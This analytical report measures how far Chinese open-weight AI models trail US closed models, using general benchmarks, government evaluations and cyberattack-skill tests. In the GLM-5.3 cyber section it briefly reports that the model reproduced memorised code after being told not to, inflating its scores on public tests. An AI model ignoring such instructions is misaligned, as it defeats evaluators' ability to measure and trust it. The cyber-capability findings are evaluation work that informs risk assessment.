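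Missing models may well make the measured lag too long. If a tester skips the first open-weight model that could have crossed a threshold, the lag is measured to a later model that does. METR warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. ARC Prize had no official ARC-AGI-2 result for DeepSeek-V4 Pro when the study came out, although CAISI had tested the model under different settings. A reader calculated that an official score of around 40% or more could have added lags of about five months and of eight to nine months to the study's results, and this was accepted in the reply.

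Ihle and colleagues rejected data points where a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include a data point it had rejected. The decisions are public, but other reviewers might have decided differently.

Closed developers have had access to some private test questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC's semi-private questions pass through the servers of every closed developer whose model is tested, while open-weight models usually run on outside hosts. If closed developers trained on these questions, their models would have reached score thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private tests would look too long.

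There is some evidence against cheating on FrontierMath. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in two attempts, including five of the withheld problems. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI has. The numbers are small, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern. No similar check exists for ARC's semi-private set.

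The public and private benchmarks also differ in who ran them. About 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics, come from developers' own reports. On Humanity's Last Exam, every threshold that an open-weight model crossed depends on a score the model's developer reported. Developers can choose flattering settings, which would shorten the measured lag on public benchmarks even if they never trained on the questions. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tasks each had a single independent tester who ran every model.

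WeirdML and ARC contain problems unlike most people's work, whereas the public tests have more ordinary science, mathematics and coding. Some of the extra lag on private tests may therefore come from unfamiliar subjects rather than from hidden questions. The study found the longest lag in its "reasoning" category, but all three benchmarks in that category are private, so the data can't separate the two causes.

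Most of these biases make the lag on private tests look too long, and self-reported scores make the lag on public tests look too short, so the true difference between the two lags is probably smaller than the four months the study found. Tuning to the public tests probably still explains part of it, because the incentive is strong and nobody has shown that the other explanations account for the whole difference.

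### Newer results, test by test

Four private or little-known tests, run by independent groups, provide a check on the 8-to-10-month lag. The newest results are from July to September 2026.

Chinese open-weight models trail Western closed models by at least seven months on FrontierMath, a math benchmark. Epoch AI keeps 290 of its 300 main problems private and lets every model reason at length and run Python code. Aigazine's *Chinese AI Models Trail Frontier Systems by 7 Months on Math Benchmarks* used Epoch AI's data to report that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on those problems in early 2026, with a clearer gap on harder ones. The lag had changed little by July, when Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old according to scaling01.

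METR's newest result for a Chinese model dates from November 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes. This was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and less than half the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR gives for GPT-5. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new set included no results for Chinese models, as the forum user louismegatron points out in *louismegatron's Shortform*. METR's tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours, so its figures are of little use for estimating the lag in 2026.

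louismegatron argues from the older data that a Chinese model can match a closed one if it simply tries each task twice, and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A second attempt at a task helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed third had an even chance of success, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if attempts were independent across all tasks. The user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

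Kimi K3 scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, a record for open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had scored about 69%, so the lag was at least five months when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. GPT-5.5 had reached 85% by then. Kimi K3's score depends heavily on how long it reasons, and at its lowest reasoning setting it scored 12.4%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1 it scored 94.5%, which is too close to full marks to be very informative.

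The remaining test is Epoch AI's IKEA furniture benchmark, on which Chinese open-weight models trail Western closed models by about seven months. It uses 60 photographs from three builds, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Few developers are likely to have trained a model for this task on purpose, so the result is useful evidence about skills that developers have not specifically trained.

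| Test | Newest Chinese or open-weight result | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about level | about 8 months |
| FrontierMath | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, still ahead | at least 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, still ahead | at least 5 months |
| IKEA furniture | best open-weight model, September 2026 | best earlier closed models | about 7 months |

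These lags are somewhat shorter than the study's figures, as expected for backward-looking lags. About seven months is a fair estimate of the lag on unfamiliar or very hard problems up to the autumn of 2026. None of the four results covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did much better than Kimi K3 on public composites.

### Whether the lag is longer still on real work

Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, though they call this speculation. They reason that developers also train on the general types of task that private benchmarks use. Large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and they are under less pressure to do well on benchmarks.

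The best support comes from professional tasks with a strict pass mark. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built a test of realistic tax work in which a model passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%, and Kimi K3 passed none. No Chinese model in the results passed more than 1.6%. Scores this close to zero can't show how many months behind the Chinese models are. Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, passed only 3.2%, so the weakness isn't limited to open-weight models.

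Vals AI's test of professional work gives almost the opposite result. It uses private questions that experts wrote about finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, and runs every model in the same software. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that Kimi K3 came third on Vals AI's overall index, behind only Claude Fable 5, with 75.1%, and Claude Opus 5, with 74.8%. Fable 5 had come out about seven weeks before Kimi K3's weights, so the lag on this index was less than two months, assuming Vals AI had tested the other leading closed models.

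Tests with private questions therefore don't always show a long lag. Vals AI's tests cover work that companies pay for and that developers train their models for most, while WeirdML and ARC test skills that few customers need. This fits the idea that developers have tuned their models to popular tasks, and that the tuning carries over to new questions of the same type.

The pass mark may explain much of the conflict over tax work. If one mistake ruins a 40-step job, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 67% of such jobs, while one that is right 97% of the time will finish 30%. The two would look almost equal on a test that gave marks for each step.

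Experienced users describe a similar difference. Lambert finds open-weight models less robust, with more trouble in long sessions and more frequent restarts. Yet he calls them genuinely strong and says they do unexpectedly well on many little-known benchmarks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranks that model third in peak performance, after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SemiAnalysis, whose staff still prefer Fable, considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding jobs that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, it says nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

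Standard tests may underestimate Chinese open-weight models. Interconnects notes that Epoch AI's index and CAISI's evaluations use simple setups, where the model gets a command line and a fixed budget, although developers train their models to work inside fuller coding tools. Closed developers do this too, so it isn't clear which group's scores the simple setups lower more.

In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By SemiAnalysis's count, Fireworks, which hosts AI models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Low prices explain some of this demand. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable of these models, costs half as much per token as Claude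 Opus 5.5, according to Willison.

Heavy use shows that the models are good enough for many jobs, but they could still lag by seven months or more. A developer who needs routine code has little reason to pay for a model that can also do research mathematics. One reader of the LessWrong study, who had access to Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes chose a small Qwen model instead because it forced them to supervise the code more closely. The claim that the lag is longer on real work is plausible for long jobs where one error has serious consequences, but the evidence from Vals AI and from paying users is against it for shorter, more common tasks.

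## US government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI runs Chinese and American models through the same tests and publishes the scores. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek-V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model six months older. Both figures are close to the lag of about seven months on independent private tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public leaderboard, the same two models looked only two or three months behind.

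CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the findings.

### How CAISI combines its tests

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it applies the theory to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

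1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI (2026) chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It also makes the scores easy to interpret. A model's odds on a task are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, which here equals e^(θ − δ). When one model's odds are divided by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out. A given lead in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

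odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times (10^1.15) the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 61% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time.

A factor of 14 looks smaller in a benchmark's overall percentage, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro had a 10% chance on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the rest, it would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score about 80%. The real gaps on the three tests where V4 Pro did worst were slightly larger than this gap of roughly 30 points.

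CAISI sorts its benchmarks into domains such as mathematics and software engineering. In the V4 Pro evaluation, it gave every domain equal weight, and every benchmark equal weight within its domain. A benchmark alone in its domain therefore counted three times as much as one that shared a domain with two others.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results on 12 December. It used eight benchmarks in four domains and compared the model with two closed American models, the open-weight gpt-oss, and three earlier DeepSeek models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by each model except the two oldest DeepSeek models.

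| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
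| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

K2 Thinking did best on exam-style questions. It had the top score on SMT 2025, although it led GPT-5 by less than one of the test's 58 problems. It did worst on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. On all three agentic benchmarks it trailed Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, more than five months before K2 Thinking.

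CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The cyber results were mixed, with a gain of 14 points on CVE-Bench and none on Cybench. CAISI gave no overall score, lag estimate or confidence intervals for this model, so it isn't clear which of the smaller differences are real.

### DeepSeek-V4 Pro, May 2026

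CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks, adding abstract reasoning as a fifth domain, and compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

V4 Pro did much worse on three of the nine benchmarks than on the other six:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
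|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| Average of the other six | 92% | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6, a model about two months old, on six of the nine tests: SWE-Bench Verified, two science tests and three mathematics tests. It was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the other three. These carry half the weight because they include CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, each the only test in its domain.

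CAISI and DeepSeek reached different estimates of the lag mainly because CAISI also used harder tests that DeepSeek had left out. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and CAISI found much the same on its six easier tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test.

The six easier tests leave little room for a better model to pull ahead. Every model scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests. The six tests are also public, so developers can train for them. But V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too, so secrecy can't fully explain its uneven results. A leaderboard made up mostly of tests like these six would put V4 Pro close to the frontier, which may be why the Intelligence Index had it only 2.2 months behind.

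The choice of tests matters far more here than random error. If GPT-5's score was about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points in a little over eight months, or roughly 55 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress, though its lead over GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error. These margins don't include any error from testing the wrong skills. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and estimated the full score from those.

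CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI evaluated the model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its closest American match overall was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

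The assessment covered cyber, software engineering, science and knowledge, and mathematics. The comparison models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. CAISI drew 95% intervals around the overall scores on its chart and gave a standard error for nearly every benchmark score. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of a score.

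GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on all three mathematics tests, no worse than Opus 4.8. It was weakest on PortBench, where it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

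The apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six is hard to trust. On the seven non-cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro differed by at most 2.1 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A model that only equalled V4 Pro in mid-June would have been ten months behind, because GPT-5 was ten months old by then.

GLM-5.2 scored higher than V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles, 39% against an estimated 32%. But CAISI had changed its tests, adding a second current cyber benchmark and dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three worst benchmarks. Some of the two-month improvement may come from that change. Outsiders can't easily work out how much of it does, because CAISI didn't publish the overall scores as numbers.

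In an outside assessment, *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi wrote that one could make a case for a similar lag of four to seven months, judging only by public releases and the core tasks the model can do. GLM-5.2 tied with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, which would make the lag only about three months, but it did worse on benchmarks that developers are less likely to target. thezvi suspects that GLM-5.2 was heavily distilled from Claude, partly because it often identifies itself as Claude. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones, so distillation could help explain the low PortBench score.

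GLM-5.2 appears to be the newest Chinese model with a general CAISI evaluation. CAISI's later work covers only cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3. CAISI's work therefore provides no check on the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release.

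### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda", and its official duties give some grounds for suspicion. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists among them assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The K2 Thinking evaluation also measured how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points.

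Such an agenda could bias estimates of the lag in either direction, since a long lag makes American companies look dominant and a short one strengthens the case for restrictions on China. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. The committees argued that the US could no longer safely assume a six-month lead in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

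Other evaluators have reached similar results, which is the best reply to the charge of bias. Epoch AI's index also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, a lag of eight and a half months. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI matched the same two models on cyber skills. The British result is weaker support because the two institutes work together and their governments are allies.

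The Decoder also objects that CAISI portrays a widening gap, while independent measurements show a roughly constant one. Both descriptions can be true, because a constant lag in months becomes a wider gap in points when progress speeds up. In the text of its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI puts the lead at roughly eight months and does not claim that it is growing. Its next evaluation implied a shorter lead.

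Chinese state media favour measuring the gap in performance, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. CAISI's results show a similarly small gap on the six easier tests, where V4 Pro averaged 4 percentage points less than GPT-5.5, even though CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind overall.

PortBench raises a separate problem, because CAISI built it and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair. It may also depend on a fairly narrow skill, since Opus 4.8 did no better on it than Opus 4.6 despite gaining 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified. But PortBench can't account for V4 Pro's lag by itself, because it carried only a tenth of the weight among the nine tests. V4 Pro did just as badly on the public hacking puzzles and on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation runs.

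CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. This rules out dropping a test because a Chinese model did well on it, but doesn't show that the original mix was right. A different mix could have given V4 Pro a lag of two months. CAISI also published a chart comparing the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with only those in CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged. This selection exaggerates the contrast, but the eight-month figure comes from the full suite.

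CAISI's testing looks mostly fair to the Chinese models. It downloaded their weights, used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used a prompt from Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI turned off the external safeguards on American models for the capability tests, so those models may have scored higher than the versions the public can use. That is reasonable for a comparison of capabilities.

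The token limit is more debatable. CAISI gave each model the same token budget for most agentic tasks, which may disadvantage a model that needs many cheap tokens to finish a task. thezvi says GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens. A dollar limit might have helped it or V4 Pro, but CAISI didn't report results under one.

The overall lag may be the wrong figure to use for biological misuse. The CAISI capability tests closest to biology are FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond, which also cover physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on FrontierScience and 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 79.5% and 90.9% for Opus 4.8. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these tests give no clear evidence that GLM-5.2 was behind Opus 4.8 in science. But they consist of written questions with short or multiple-choice answers, and a model could do well on them without being much help in a laboratory.

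## Cyberattack skills, the best-measured dangerous capability

Official evaluators have measured how many months open-weight models trail in cyberattack skill. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. Such measurements also show how well general scores predict a dangerous skill, which matters for skills that have been tested less thoroughly. For the two models with both a general and a cyber estimate, the lag on general scores was two or three months longer than the lag on short cyber tasks.

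Cyberattack skills suit this kind of measurement because a computer can check most of the results. Testers give a model a program with a known flaw, or a simulated network, and see whether it breaks in. They can run the same task on every new model, which builds a dated record of closed models' results to compare open models with.

### AISI's two kinds of test

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the two models it thought most likely to lead open-weight models in cyber skills when they were released. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and sorted them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

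The longer test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek-V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of 4 months | level with Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of 5 months |
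| Simulated network | as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of just under 7 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lag of at least 7 months |

The headline range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. V4 Pro could be further behind on the network, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models for cyber skills.

Both models had a longer lag on the network than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A stall also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long job on track. In *Import AI 465*, Clark takes the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. That fits users' complaints about long sessions,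 though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The drop looks real, but AISI hasn't published the results for individual 2025 models, and the 2026 figure covers only two models. The short-task result is better supported than the trend, because the closest closed models stayed the same when AISI reran the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a much larger token budget.

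### What the lower prices add

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro.

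Price matters because a model can often do more when it uses more tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measures cyber skill by the length of the tasks a model can complete. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it was limited to two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when the limit was ten million. Task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens increased it by about as much as ten months of progress.

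Lyptus estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. The length of task that models can manage doubles in that time, so open models could manage tasks about half as long. A user who spent the money saved by choosing an open model on more tokens might make up that difference. But Lyptus measured the benefit of extra tokens on a closed model, and GLM-5.2's stall on AISI's network suggests that open-weight models may benefit less on long attacks.

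### Kimi K3 and the harder tests

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench in July 2026. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The table combines their figures with the exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

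| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without producing one complete exploit. The score therefore makes the model look closer to the leaders than it was at the final and most dangerous stage.

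Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 had only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Its single success shows that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone had given it access. Unlike real companies' networks, this one had no defenders or alarms.

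The two institutes didn't estimate a lag from these results. Kimi K3's overall cyber score had an unusually wide margin of error because it was based only on ExploitBench.

As in CAISI's other tests, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. Their public versions have safeguards against this kind of work. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For a malicious user, the difference between the models is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

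### The jump of April 2026

UK AISI measured the lag using open-weight models that matched closed models released by February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will match those gains.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and fitting a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

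Mythos Preview improved most clearly at writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding new ones. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

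After a jump like this, the backward-looking lag is no longer a good estimate of the forward-looking one. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend, four to seven months behind, they would have needed those months plus another seven to match Mythos Preview. That is 11 to 14 months in all, which puts the match between March and June 2027. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 7 to 10 months. A planner who read "four to seven months" as the time left before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview would therefore have underestimated it.

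The backward-looking lag also becomes less precise after a jump in scores. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 on 7 April. An open-weight model with 158 points and another with 165 would have the same lag, because closed models first reached both scores on 7 April.

### How far open-weight models have come since

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, launched in August 2026, narrowed the gap faster than the old trend implied. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its cyber score at 160, two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview. They caution that some of the index's scores rest on only a few tests.

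Barry's estimate of six to seven months comes from this comparison. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 had passed GPT-5.4, which was then seven months old, but not the April models, which were about six months old. CAISI estimated a lag of around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two figures may describe the same result on different dates, since Mythos Preview was a little over four months old when GLM-5.3 came out and a little over six months old when Epoch AI published its estimate.

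GLM-5.3 comes closer to Mythos Preview in tests of exploit writing. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, concluded that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", five months after the company announced Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other results also point to a large gain. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

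GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had scored 83.8%. This is weak evidence of how the two models compare, because Epoch AI thinks the best models already score about as high on CyberGym as its flawed questions allow.

GLM-5.3 was much further behind on long attacks. When the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on single skills than on whole operations. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which could inflate its scores on public tests whose solutions are online.

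Whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the threshold. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that GLM-5.3 crosses it "by all measures". That is too strong, since GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The closed models' lead lasted four or five months if the threshold is the ability to build complete exploits unaided, but if it is equal overall skill, the lead had passed six months by October and had not ended.

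Lambert also argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends in cyberattacks without causing a disaster. After a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks in October, Lambert largely kept to this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

Closed models have since improved, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

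### How well general scores predict cyber skill

On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber skills, where NIST compares it with Opus 4.6. V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's general score and five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. A planner who relied on the general score would have expected both models' cyber skills to arrive later than they did.

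Kimi K3, by contrast, was less competitive in cyberattack skills than in general capability. It scored well above earlier open-weight models on the ECI and level with a closed model less than five months old, but on ExploitBench it beat GLM-5.2 by only 8 points and trailed the leading American models by 44.

Most of the apparent difference between the cyber and general lags in Epoch AI's figures comes from the method. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the cyber index in October, while the general lag averaged four months in early 2026. That average uses a generous rule for ties, and Epoch AI's strict rule gives six months. General scores therefore seem to predict the cyber lag of open-weight models as a group reasonably well, but can be off by months for a single model.

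One reason is that a model's skill in a field depends on what its developer trained it on. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, as the White House's science adviser alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about the subject. This explanation fits the scores, but the scores don't prove that Moonshot used Claude's answers.

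Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattack skills didn't last. About three months after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as the same model with a great deal of further training. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. A model's low score in one field can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do after more training. UK AISI cautions that its own results, which cover only cyber skills, support no inference about other capabilities.

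### Moonshot's decision to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot didn't release the version that scored 90.5%. It removed material about cyberattacks from the public model's training, and that model scored 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model on general scores.

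This is good evidence that a developer can choose to lengthen the lag in one field, though perhaps not by much. The model's odds of solving a task fell from 9.5:1 to about 4.3:1, a factor of 2.2. Between Kimi K3 and the uncut K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had raised those odds 19-fold in about a hundred days. At that pace, the cut set the model back roughly four weeks. At the slower pace of the American frontier on CAISI's general scale, the same drop would equal about two and a half months of progress. Both conversions are rough because they treat a mixed set of tasks as equally hard.

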